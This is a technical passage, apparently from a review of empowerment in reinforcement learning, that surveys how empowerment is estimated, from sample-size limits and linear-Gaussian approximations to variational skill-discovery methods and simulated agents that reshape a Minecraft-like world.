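All these calculations assume that the agent already has the table of probabilities. Mohamed and Rezende treat obtaining this table as a separate obstacle, because an agent usually does not know how its world responds to its actions and has to estimate this from experience. Small samples can lead the agent to overestimate its empowerment. Suppose it presses each of the four buttons once at the screen of random pictures and happens to see four different pictures. If it assumed that each button always produces the picture it saw, it would estimate its empowerment at 2 bits, although the true value is zero.

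More data solves this problem when the table is small. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a number of samples sufficient to estimate the joint probabilities of two variables to a chosen accuracy. For five actions and five cells, 4,387 samples ensure with 99% confidence that the errors in the 25 probabilities add up to at most 0.1. For the 25 two-step sequences and 13 cells of the open grid, the number is 45,976. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions or sequences times the number of outcomes, so the guarantee is useless for the 2 × 10¹² ten-step sequences in Crafter.

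*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) showed that the number of samples limits how large a lower bound on mutual information can be established when nothing is known about the two variables. Suppose a method takes N independent samples and, whatever the variables are, reports a value that the true mutual information exceeds at least 99% of the time. If N is at least 50, the method will almost always report no more than 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. This limit is about 27 bits for a thousand samples and about 47 bits for a million. Raising it to 100 bits would take at least 9 × 10¹³ samples.

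If 1,000 sensor readings are all different, the sensor might have endlessly many possible readings, but it might also have only a million. By the same reasoning as in the birthday paradox, 1,000 random draws from a million equally likely readings contain no repeats about 60% of the time. A variable with a million values has at most 20 bits of entropy, and a cautious method cannot report much more than that because it cannot rule out this case.

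*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes more broadly that any high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. This is too strong for empowerment. Many empowerment values in small worlds are only a few bits, and McAllester and Stratos's limit rules nothing out at that size. More importantly, McAllester and Stratos's theorem assumes that the distributions of both variables are unknown, but an agent chooses its own actions and so knows their distribution.

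This knowledge can make a large difference. Suppose an agent sets 100 switches by tossing a fair coin for each, so its actions have exactly 100 bits of entropy. A program then guesses every switch position from the sensor reading. If it gets all 100 right in each of 1,000 new trials, one can be 99% confident that it makes a mistake in fewer than 0.5% of trials. The readings then leave at most about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the switches, so the mutual information, and therefore the agent's empowerment, is at least about 99.5 bits. Without information about the coin tosses, a method could certify only 27 bits from the same number of trials.

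McAllester and Stratos note that their limit does not affect upper bounds on uncertainty of this kind, and that estimators without guarantees may still be useful. For empowerment, their theorem is a reason for caution about methods that ignore how the agent chose its actions. The switch trials are also demanding because all 1,000 must begin in the same state. An agent that rarely returns to a state cannot estimate its empowerment there this way unless it can generalise from what happened in similar states.

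## Approximations that use a model of the environment

An agent with a model of its environment can try out action sequences in the model instead of repeatedly returning to the same state to test them. The model may consist of known equations, such as those for a pendulum's motion, or the agent may learn it from experience. Exact empowerment still takes a lot of computation, even with a good model, so researchers have simplified either the set of action sequences or the effects of the actions.

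### Sampling the outcomes

Jung and colleagues adapted the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to environments with continuous states and a finite set of actions. For each action sequence, the algorithm calculates how far the sequence's outcomes lie from the pooled outcomes of all sequences. With continuous states, this distance is an integral, which they estimate by averaging over random samples (a Monte Carlo method). They draw 200 outcomes of each sequence from the model and calculate how likely each outcome is under that sequence and under all the others. They leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

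In their experiments, they assume that the outcomes of each sequence follow a normal distribution, which is easy to sample. This assumption fails if, for example, a sequence can leave the agent on either side of an obstacle. The normal distribution would then be centred in between, where the agent never ends up.

Jung and colleagues simulated systems that had no randomness, so they added noise by hand. With too little noise, every action sequence has a distinct outcome and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, while too much noise makes the outcomes hard to tell apart. They chose the noise, the horizon and the time step by trial and error.

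One of their tests used a motor-driven pendulum, a one-metre rod with a mass of one kilogram. Holding the rod horizontal takes 9.81 newton metres of torque, but the motor provides at most 5, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it to the top. The agent chose from five torques and looked three steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead. Following the greedy rule, it swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced, taking nearly the same path as a controller optimised for this task.

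With 125 three-step sequences, each update for a single state requires computing about 3 million terms, and a fourth step would multiply this by 25. For harder systems, the researchers looked further ahead by holding each action for several simulation steps. An agent riding a simulated bicycle then stayed upright from a wide range of starting positions, because falling would have left it with no empowerment.

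They also tested an acrobot, two rods with a motor only at the joint between them, like a gymnast who hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. Maximising empowerment led the agent to swing both rods up into a handstand and balance there. It balanced by using one of its three actions, a controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand, so it did not work out how to balance by itself.

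In another experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves. It used Gaussian-process regression, which fits smooth functions to observed transitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To predict several steps ahead, it fed its best guess for one step into the prediction for the next. This ignores the uncertainty of the earlier guesses, which makes later predictions overconfident. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible over the short horizons they used.

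An agent that sought only its estimated empowerment might never try unfamiliar actions, so they added an optimistic correction:

adjusted empowerment = E + u(log₂ N − E).

Here E is the estimated empowerment of the state an action leads to, N is the number of action sequences, and u runs from 0 for a confident prediction of that state to 1 for a very uncertain one. With 125 sequences, an action with a very uncertain result scores the maximum of 6.97 bits. Part of the agent's early exploration therefore came from this correction rather than from empowerment.

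The agent settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that was given the goal through a cost function, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states into cells. It performed somewhat better in the end, as measured by the cost function. RMAX learned about each cell separately, whereas the Gaussian processes could generalise between similar states, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in learning speed was due to empowerment.

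### Keeping only some action sequences

*Impoverished Empowerment*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, reduces the number of action sequences instead. It limits their bandwidth, which restricts how many different sequences the agent can use, and finds that the limited set concentrates on the most important ones. Jung and colleagues report that this lets the agent look more than ten times as far ahead in discrete worlds for a similar amount of computation.

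Suppose an agent with five actions keeps only 20 sequences after each step and extends each of them by every action. It evaluates at most 100 sequences per step, or fewer than 2,000 over twenty steps, instead of all 5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion possible twenty-step sequences.

Discarding sequences that duplicate the effects of others does not lower the empowerment estimate. On the open grid, 13 of the 25 two-step sequences are enough to reach every cell and give the full 3.70 bits, but keeping only four would give at most 2 bits. Pruning at each step also assumes that sequences with important long-term effects already look useful in the short term. If an agent sensed only its position, picking up a key would look the same as standing still. The agent might discard the sequence that picks up the key before it got close enough to a locked door for the key to matter.

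In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony and colleagues later treated action sequences as parts of the same strategy if the sets of states that could follow them overlapped, and they applied this to the games Sokoban and Pac-Man. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. Two routes that leave the player on different squares but with the same possible futures would belong to one strategy, while pushing a box into a corner would belong to another. This grouping helps only as far as the agent can predict those futures.

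### Treating the effects of actions as linear

When actions are continuous, like forces or torques, an agent can avoid listing sequences altogether. The method, which Salge and colleagues call the quasi-linear Gaussian approximation, assumes that small actions shift the final state in proportion to their size:

s_T ≈ s̄_T + F a + noise.

Here s̄_T is the state the agent would reach if it did nothing, and a lists all the actions in the sequence. The matrix F describes how strongly each action affects each part of the final state. The noise is normally distributed. The power budget P limits the total variance of the agent's actions. Without it, the agent could overcome any noise by acting more forcefully, and its empowerment would have no upper limit.

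A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds combinations of actions that push the final state in independent directions. In a boat, one combination might move it forwards and another might turn it. Each direction is a separate channel with a gain gᵢ, which is the square of the shift produced by one unit of action, divided by the variance of the noise. If the agent gives direction i a share pᵢ of its power, its empowerment is

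E = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢ pᵢ), with shares that add up to P.

The best shares are pᵢ = max(0, w − 1/gᵢ). This rule is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water to level w into a vessel whose floor has height 1/gᵢ in direction i. The floor is lower where the gain is higher.

Suppose two directions have gains of 4 and 1, and the noise variance and power budget are both 1. The floor heights are then 0.25 and 1, so one unit of water rises to a level of 1.125, and the directions receive 0.875 and 0.125 units of power. The stronger direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + 4 × 0.875) ≈ 1.085 bits and the weaker one ½ log₂(1 + 0.125) ≈ 0.085 bits, for a total of about 1.17 bits. An equal split would give about 1.08 bits. With a budget of 0.75 or less, the agent should put all its power into the stronger direction.

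The gains are the squares of the singular values of F. This follows from the formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to flocks. Some other papers write the formula with the singular values themselves, which here are 2 and 1. That version would give 0.82 bits, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

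The method is fast because F needs only one column for each action variable at each step. Doubling the horizon doubles the width of the matrix, whereas it would square the number of action sequences if they were listed individually. The method assumes that the agent's actions are small enough for their effects to be linear. Salge and colleagues make this assumption informally and do not derive a bound on the error. The approximation can fail badly when there are thresholds or collisions. If friction holds a heavy box in place until the agent pushes hard, small pushes have no effect, so the agent's calculated influence over the box is zero. If a wall is just beyond the reach of small actions, the agent's calculated empowerment is the same as on an open floor, even though the wall would block larger movements.

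### Why the pendulum ends up upright

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* uses this approximation to link empowerment to a system's sensitivity. The entries of F are derivatives of later states with respect to earlier actions, so empowerment is high where a small action makes a large difference later. This resembles what Lyapunov exponents measure, which is how quickly two nearly identical trajectories separate. Applying the calculation to one action and a single state in the distant future gives a version of these exponents restricted to directions the agent can control. Applying it to one action and the whole trajectory that follows gives a quantity related to causal entropic forces, but it counts only variety caused by the agent.

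A pendulum is most sensitive to pushes when it is upright. Suppose a brief push gives a one-metre pendulum at rest a speed of 10 degrees per second. Without gravity, it would move 5 degrees in half a second. If it starts upright, gravity pulls it further in the direction of the push, so after half a second it has moved about 7.3 degrees and is travelling at 25 degrees per second. If it starts hanging straight down, gravity pulls it back, so it has moved only 3.2 degrees and has almost stopped. The same small pushes therefore lead to a wider range of angles and speeds from the upright position, and the agent's empowerment is higher there.

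This argument depends on where the noise enters. Random jolts to the pendulum grow in the same way as the agent's pushes, so if they were the only noise, this growth would not make the pushes easier to detect. Noise in the final sensor reading does not grow, so the larger movements at the top are easier to distinguish from it. The paper therefore includes sensor noise and calls it essential for comparing states.

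In simulation, agents that followed any of the three measures swung a pendulum up and balanced it. They looked only half a second ahead and had at most 1 newton metre of torque. The agent using ordinary empowerment took about 13 seconds to reach the top, and the other two took about 10. Agents using ordinary empowerment also balanced both a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. Unlike Jung and colleagues' acrobot, the double-pendulum agent had no ready-made balancing action.

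Engineers also usually set balancing as the task in these systems, so the results look like solutions to an assigned problem. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment would not match the goal of holding the pendulum at a slant. The pendulum experiments show that empowerment can find a sensitive state that is hard to reach, but they do not show that sensitive states are generally the useful ones.

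### Learning a space in which the effects are linear

Calculating F requires a differentiable model, and camera images are a poor basis for one because pixels rarely change in proportion to an action. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) instead train neural networks to map observations and action sequences to vectors whose relationship is approximately linear. They call this method Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment (Latent-GCE).

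One network encodes observations, another encodes action sequences, and a third produces a matrix G for each encoded starting state. The networks are trained so that G multiplied by the encoded actions predicts the encoded final state. Decoders must also recover the original observations and actions, which prevents the encoders from making prediction trivial by discarding all information. Applying the water-filling algorithm to G then gives an estimate of empowerment, which a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses as its reward.

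Latent-GCE was the only one of three methods tested that consistently led the agent to balance a simulated pendulum at the top. The other two used variational bounds, which are computable limits on empowerment obtained by training approximate models. All three succeeded in the easier task of moving a ball to the middle of a box. Latent-GCE also worked from 64-by-64-pixel images of the pendulum, given in pairs because a single image doesn't show speed. Its map of empowerment resembled one calculated from the equations of motion, and the agent learned to swing the pendulum up. In a harder test, Latent-GCE kept Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, standing over a 200-step trial, while random actions made it fall. Because the comparison was with random actions, the test provides little evidence of how Latent-GCE compares with other methods on such robots.

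Zhao and colleagues' estimate can be unbiased, as they describe it, only if the learned linear channel is accurate and its noise is realistic. The units of the encoded space are also arbitrary. If an encoder doubled every number it produced, the decoder could halve them again. The gains in the earlier example would rise from 4 and 1 to 16 and 4, and with the same noise the estimate would rise from 1.17 to 2.39 bits, even though the agent had no more influence. The training objective doesn't set this scale in a meaningful way, so the estimates are better suited to comparing states within one trained model than to measuring empowerment in bits.

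### Linearising around a plan

The usual linear-Gaussian controller, which considers small perturbations around zero action, must compute how empowerment changes from state to state before it can choose an action, and this requires second derivatives of the dynamics. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* reports that this controller failed on Hopper, where its empowerment estimates fluctuated wildly and fell to a low value.

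The paper's own controller instead linearises around a planned action sequence and improves the plan by trying variations, so it needs only first derivatives. It can account for large planned movements, but the effects of small variations around the plan must still be linear. After a fall, it got Hopper back up into a crouch and kept it there. The crouch was more empowered by this measure than standing straight, so the upright position, which is best for a pendulum, is not always best for a legged robot.

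The researchers also tested whether empowerment helps with an assigned task. They started several pendulums hanging down and gave a reward only when the pendulums were nearly upright. With this reward alone, none of four search methods solved the task. The table shows the share of time the pendulums spent upright after the initial swing-up period, as a range over the four methods.

| System | Empowerment alone | Empowerment and task reward |
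|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Pole on a cart | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | 0–3% | 0–86% |

Empowerment brought the pendulums close enough to the top for the task reward to take effect. The test suited empowerment, because the task was to reach a state that empowerment already favours. Results varied greatly with the search method, and two of the four methods never succeeded on the double pendulum, even with both the empowerment and task rewards.

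The controller was also very sensitive to the horizon, and a longer one did not always help. In complex environments it needed many parallel simulations, whereas a controller with a well-designed task reward can often solve difficult problems with fewer. The researchers suggest that larger systems will need estimators that do not assume linear effects and normally distributed noise.

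## Approximations learned by neural networks and skill discovery

An agent can also estimate its influence by training a neural network to identify its actions from their results. The agent does not need to predict what an action will do. If the network is accurate, different actions must have had different effects. Most skill discovery methods use this idea to teach an agent distinguishable behaviours without assigning it a task.

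### A lower bound from guessing

Suppose an agent in state s picks a skill z at random and later observes a state s₊. The mutual information between them is the uncertainty about the skill before the observation minus the uncertainty afterwards, H(Z) − H(Z | S₊, s). The first term is known because the agent chose the distribution of skills. The second depends on the true probability of each skill given the outcome, p(z | s, s₊), which is usually unknown. David Barber and Felix Agakov showed in 2003 that a network's guess, q(z | s, s₊), can take its place:

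I(Z; S₊ | s) ≥ H(Z) + E[log₂ q(z | s, s₊)],

where E is the average over skills and their outcomes. The proof takes one step. Using the wrong probabilities makes the skill look harder to identify, and it adds exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q to the remaining uncertainty. This divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side cannot exceed the mutual information. The two sides are equal if the guesses match the true probabilities.

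With eight equally likely skills, H(Z) is 3 bits. If the average log-probability the network gives the true skill is log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.51, the bound is 3 − 0.51 ≈ 2.49 bits. A network that gives every skill a probability of 1/8 yields a bound of zero, whatever the skills do.

Overconfidence lowers the bound. Suppose each of the eight skills reaches its own target 80% of the time and otherwise ends at one of the other seven targets at random. The mutual information is then 1.72 bits. A network that gives the most likely skill a probability of 0.8 reaches this value, but one that gives it 0.99 yields 1.10 bits because it assigns very little probability to the correct skill when its top guess is wrong. If a network is confidently wrong often enough, the bound can be negative.

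### Estimating empowerment from experience

In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende applied the bound to the original, open-loop definition of empowerment. Their decoder network takes the starting and final states and predicts the sequence of actions between them. It predicts one action at a time, using its earlier predictions, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. It learns from transitions the agent has experienced and needs no model of the environment.

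Empowerment also requires the best distribution over action sequences. For a fixed decoder, this distribution has a simple form. Let u(a) be the average log₂-probability that the decoder gives to sequence a when the agent carries it out. The best probability of a is then proportional to 2 to the power u(a), and the estimated empowerment is

E(s) = log₂ Σ 2^u(a), summed over all sequences.

On the open grid, if only one two-step sequence reaches a cell, that cell contributes 1 to the sum. Five sequences end at the starting cell, so an accurate decoder gives each a probability of 1/5, and together they also contribute 1. The contributions of the 13 cells add up to 13, which gives the correct log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. With a perfect decoder, alternating between updating the decoder and the action probabilities is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

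The sum still runs over every sequence, so Mohamed and Rezende trained another network to output its logarithm directly. The estimate then takes little compute, but the network can err in either direction, so its output is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

They compared the method with exact calculation in worlds of at most 400 states, using 20-by-20-pixel images and a horizon of five steps. In a world with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. An agent that only compares neighbouring states needs the ranking more than the exact values, so this is good evidence that the method works in small worlds. It has proved hard to train in larger ones. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that its own implementation, written because no public code exists, gave unstable and sometimes enormous estimates early in training.

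### From action sequences to skills

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), which Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra proposed in 2016, replaced action sequences with skills. The network only has to predict a skill's label, and each skill can respond to what the agent observes. According to *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025), the agent receives no reward until the last step, when it receives the log-probability that the network assigns to the skill it was using. Training alternates between teaching the network to recognise the current skills and changing the skills to make them easier to recognise.

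Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN, 2018) rewards the agent at each step according to how well a network can identify the skill from the current state. Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS, 2020) instead bases the reward on how much knowing the skill helps predict the next state from the current one.

Metric-Aware Abstraction (METRA), from 2024, was a response to the fact that mutual information ignores distance. Its designers argued that mutual information cannot produce large sets of skills in continuous worlds, and replaced it with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart outcomes are. METRA learns an encoder φ that turns each state into a vector, and scores a step from s to s′ as

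z · (φ(s′) − φ(s)).

A skill is a direction z, and a step scores high if it moves the encoded state in that direction. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng et al., 2025) introduced contrastive successor features (CSF), which returned to mutual information but kept this way of scoring.

CSF uses a contrastive bound. The network scores the skill the agent used alongside randomly drawn alternatives. The estimate is the average of log₂(K × share), where K is the number of candidates and the share is the exponentiated score of the skill used, divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all candidates. With eight candidates and a share of 0.7, this again gives 2.49 bits. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ K, however many skills the agent can tell apart. *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses 1,024 candidates, which limits its estimate to 10 bits.

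CSF trains its skills with a reward that omits the term comparing the true skill with the alternatives, because that term discourages exploration. The remaining reward is useful for learning but is no longer a lower bound on mutual information.

Two pairs of skills illustrate how these methods reward different behaviour. In the first pair, the agent walks once around a ring of cells, clockwise or anticlockwise, and ends where it began. In the second, it walks ten steps left or right along a corridor and then stands still for ninety steps. The quantities come from *Scaling Empowered Agents*, and the values apply to a network that guesses perfectly.

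| Method | Information between the skill and… | Opposite loops, bits | Opposite ends, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | the final state, given the first | 0 | 1 |
| DIAYN | any state along the way | 0 | 1 |
| DADS | the next state, given the current one | 1 | 0.01 |
| CSF | the current and next states together | 1 | 1 |

METRA's encoder optimises an approximation of the CSF quantity. The loops pass through the same cells equally often, so only the direction of each step distinguishes them. In the corridor, DADS counts only the first step, because after that the agent's position already reveals the skill. VIC's quantity is the closest to effective empowerment, the influence a set of skills actually exerts from a given starting state.

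### Whether mutual information is enough

Levy and colleagues argue that mutual information is a sound objective and that earlier methods were optimising a poor estimate of it. By 2025, many researchers had instead concluded that it should be supplemented with exploration rewards or replaced with a different objective.

The network in VIC learns to recognise the agent's current skills. The agent uses the same network to evaluate changes to those skills, but the network may be inaccurate for skills it has not been trained on, so the bound is loosest where the agent has the least experience. Suppose eight skills take the agent to different parts of a familiar room, and the network's estimate is 2.49 bits. A hall next door has eight exits, so the skills could convey the full 3 bits there if each took a different exit. If the network has not been trained on the hall and gives all skills equal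 probabilities there, the estimate is zero, and the agent's first attempts to use the hall lower its reward.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* proves that alternating between improving the skills against the network and refitting the network never reduces the mutual information, provided the network matches the true probabilities after every round. This is compatible with Levy and colleagues' less favourable argument, because the mutual information can still level off far below what the best set of skills would achieve.

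They address this by also giving the guessing network the parameters of the skill policy, so it can learn what a changed set of skills would do. A second network outputs all of these parameters at once, based on the starting observation, and its reward is the estimated mutual information of the resulting set of skills. Since there may be thousands of parameters, the researchers train a separate guessing network for each one and vary that parameter while holding the others at their current values.

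They compared the methods on skills lasting seven steps. The table gives the estimated information in bits, converted from the natural-logarithm units they used.

| Method | Room, position sensed | Room, seen as an image | Pushing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 11.5 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Same, but the guesser does not see the parameters | 5.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| VIC | 5.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
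| DIAYN | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| CSF | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An estimate of 11.5 bits corresponds to roughly 3,000 distinct skills. The second row is the most informative comparison, because only the guesser's input changes and the estimate falls by about half or more. The low scores of DIAYN and CSF are harder to interpret. Mutual information cannot be negative, so a negative score shows only that the bound is loose, and neither method was designed to maximise the information in the final state alone.

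The environments were also very simple, and the method needs a model of how they respond to actions. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, had tried to relax this requirement with a model that predicts a compressed encoding of each observation instead of the full observation, but they had not yet combined that approach with this method. Researchers usually test METRA and CSF on much larger tasks, such as controlling simulated robots with many joints, and Levy and colleagues point out that such work rarely reports the mutual information of the skills. The disagreement about whether mutual information is enough remains unresolved because the two sides have mostly tested their methods in different settings.

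### Why skill discovery does not seek empowerment

Skill discovery tries to raise effective empowerment from the states where the skills begin, but it does not look for better starting states. If an agent always starts in the corner of the large walled room, its two-step skills can convey at most 2.58 bits. From the middle they could convey 3.70 bits, but the objective does not reward the agent for going there first. Longer skills might pass through the middle, but the objective would still reward them only for how distinguishable they are when started from the corner.

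The skills are nevertheless useful for measuring the potential empowerment of a state, the influence the agent could have there. The argument combines the Barber–Agakov bound with the definition of potential empowerment:

estimate ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment.

The first inequality holds because imperfect guesses can only lower the estimate. The second holds because potential empowerment is the maximum over all sets of skills, including this one. If eight skills give an estimate of 2.49 bits, the state's potential empowerment is at least 2.49 bits. The algorithm in *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses such estimates to reward a second policy for moving to states where the agent's skills work well.

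However, an agent cannot reliably tell which of two states has more empowerment by comparing lower bounds. It might estimate 2 bits in a familiar state whose potential empowerment is 2.1 bits, and 1 bit in an unfamiliar state whose potential empowerment is 3.7 bits. It would then wrongly prefer the familiar state. Maximizing such estimates can therefore keep an agent near states it already knows, unless something else makes it explore.

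The argument also requires the agent to pick a new skill at random in the state it is measuring. Otherwise the starting state may already reveal the skill. In a corridor, for example, an agent near the left end is usually in the middle of the skill "go left", so a network trained on such moments can learn to predict "left" from the starting position alone. If the agent then picks a new skill there, this prediction is wrong half the time. The estimate is still a lower bound, but it may be far too low.

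*Scaling Empowered Agents* trained its network on moments from the middle of skills in continuous tasks, because networks trained only on the start of skills overfitted to the starting state. In the survival game Crafter, training only on the start of skills worked better, and including moments from the middle made the empowerment estimates collapse.

### What the best skills leave out

Even a perfect skill-discovery method would not learn every useful behaviour. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) showed that the best skills lie at corners of the polytope of achievable state distributions. Ji and colleagues later extended this result.

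Every corner is the best choice for some reward function, so each of these skills is optimal for some task. But the best skills do not have to include every corner, so they may not include an optimal one for every task. A channel with N possible outcomes needs at most N different inputs to reach its capacity, which is a standard result in information theory. Thirteen skills are therefore always enough in a world with 13 states, although the polytope may have vastly more corners.

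Suppose an agent can throw a ball at a left bin, a right bin or a small cup between them. The probabilities of where the ball lands are as follows.

| Throw aimed at | Left bin | Right bin | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bin | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right bin | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cup | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises mutual information uses the first two throws equally often, which conveys 0.9 bits. The outcome distribution of the third throw is only 0.06 bits from the average of the other two, so using it at all would lower the mutual information. But if the agent is later rewarded only for hitting the cup, its best skill succeeds 10% of the time, while the third throw would have succeeded 20% of the time.

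How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do when it learns its task. Ji and colleagues' guarantee about option value concerns an agent that picks one skill from a finished set. They note that Eysenbach and colleagues instead allowed the agent to adapt its distribution over future states. Such an agent could still learn to aim at the cup, starting from the skills it has.

### How learned estimates go wrong

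*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott et al., 2020) showed through theory and experiments that existing skill discovery methods covered the state space poorly. One reason is that the reward stops increasing once the network can identify every skill, whether the skills end a millimetre apart or in different rooms. The agent usually finds the tiny movements first, and then gets no more reward for going further. The paper's alternative keeps the same objective but explores first and learns the skills afterwards, so the states they cover do not depend on which states they happen to reach early in training.

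Another remedy is to add noise to the states that the network receives. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, eight skills that end in a row, one millimetre apart, convey less than 0.01 bits, while eight that end half a metre apart still convey almost 3 bits. *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses noise in this way for its continuous tasks. However, someone must choose the amount of noise, and this choice determines which differences between states count.

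Overfitting is a separate problem because it can push the estimate above the true value. The bound holds for the average over all possible outcomes, but a network can memorise the outcomes in its training data. Chance differences then look like control, as they did for the agent that faced a screen of random pictures and pressed each button only once. Testing the network on new trials would expose the error, but a training run might not if it rewards the agent using outcomes the network has recently memorised.

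Flexible networks can also reward the agent for differences that are real but trivial. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports this for a simulated four-legged robot with 42 sensor values. When the network was trained only on fresh starts, both the network and the skills came to depend on small perturbations. Estimated mutual information was high, but the robot hardly moved.

The design of the network therefore matters as much as the bound. METRA and CSF use the same encoder for the starting state and the outcome. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) argues that the two need different encoders. For example, suppose an agent arrives at a door that is open half the time and locked the other half. Being at the open door and being at the locked door reveal the same thing about how the agent got there, so they are equivalent as outcomes, but they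 are very different starting states because the agent can only go through the open door. In the paper's experiments, forcing the network to use a single encoder reduced the mutual information between skills and outcomes.

But *Scaling Empowered Agents* found that a more flexible network can make behaviour worse. It replaced the difference between two encoded states with a general network that received both states together. In a task where the four-legged robot could kick a ball around an arena of 576 cells, the ball reached 280 cells during training with the general network, compared with 539 with the original design. When the robot's whole body counted as the outcome, the general network gave higher estimates of empowerment, but the skills moved the robot less. These results do not contradict those of Bastankhah and colleagues, who recommend a different design with a pair of encoders. A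 single encoder may lose some information about control and still be useful, because it makes trivial differences harder to exploit.

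## Simulated agents that seek empowerment

The maps of mazes and boxes in the 2005 papers show where an agent would have the most empowerment. In another early experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to design an agent's body. They put a source in the middle of an infinite grid, and its signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay still or move to a neighbouring cell, and its sensor detected which of several sampling points around it had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged these points to increase the agent's four-step empowerment. In a second experiment, the sensor stayed fixed and the algorithm changed the agent's possible movements. Salge and colleagues write that in work of this kind, when each sensor carried a penalty, some sensors reliably disappeared while others added enough empowerment to outweigh it.

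### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In 2014 Salge and colleagues let an agent change its environment instead of its body. Their world consisted of cubic blocks, as in the computer game Minecraft. At each turn, the agent could move in four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. To choose among these 12 actions, it simulated the result of each one using an exact model of the world, tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from there, and counted the different positions where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count.

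The sample covers only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it misses some positions. The agent has a 37% chance of overlooking a position that one random sequence in 1,000 reaches, but less than a 0.01% chance if one in 100 reaches it. The agent therefore favoured places from which it could reach many positions by several routes. Random errors in the counts also helped it to leave places where any one step would have slightly lowered its empowerment.

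Salge and colleagues first compared three agents in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks with earth in the lowest five layers. The standard agent could climb one block at a time, the second could not climb, and the third could fly. After 1,000 turns, the climbing agent had typically dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. The flying agent had destroyed most of the earth, which only obstructed its movement. The agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of a hole. Its empowerment estimate still included the holes it could have dug. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure that counts only states from which the agent could return.

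The climbing and flying agents each built a world that suited their own body better than the other's. Building differs from moving to a better place because its benefits don't depend on the first agent's position. If another agent took the first one's place but started elsewhere in the same world, it could still use the staircase.

In another test, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Touching lava killed it. In a typical run, it took a block of earth one step from the stream, put it over the lava and crossed. The researchers had not given it a penalty for dying or a reward for crossing. It looked only for the best state one step away, so each stage of building the bridge had to increase its estimated empowerment.

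In the final experiment, lava spread across the ground from one corner. At first, the agent's possible actions led to states with about 55 to 65 reachable positions, a difference of less than a quarter of a bit, so sampling errors often determined what it did. As the lava came closer, the differences grew and the agent reacted more consistently. It survived all of the roughly 50 trials, most often by building a small island and standing on it. In other trials, it dug a covered cave with tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

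These experiments show that an agent can build useful things without instructions to build them. But because the agent counted only its own positions, empowerment here meant mobility, which staircases and bridges obviously increase. The agent also knew exactly what lava would do before touching any. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would probably have taught a conventional agent to avoid it, although that agent would have had no reason to dig tunnels.

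### Empowerment as help with a sparse reward

An agent without an exact model has to explore, and researchers disagreed about whether empowerment would make it do so. Massari, Biehl and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the agent earned a reward only at the end of the task (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021).

Two networks were trained to predict the agent's next sensor reading, one from the current reading alone and the other from the current reading and the agent's action. The agent's intrinsic reward was the amount by which including the action reduced the prediction error. An agent that pressed buttons at random would earn this reward at the dimmer, but not at the screen of random pictures once the networks had learned. A second, "curious" agent received more reward for sensor readings that a network compressed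 poorly, which are usually unfamiliar ones. A third agent had no intrinsic reward.

The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, before each agent succeeded reliably. The researchers trained each agent ten times and counted a failed run as ten million steps.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
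| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Find a key off a corridor and fetch a ball | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

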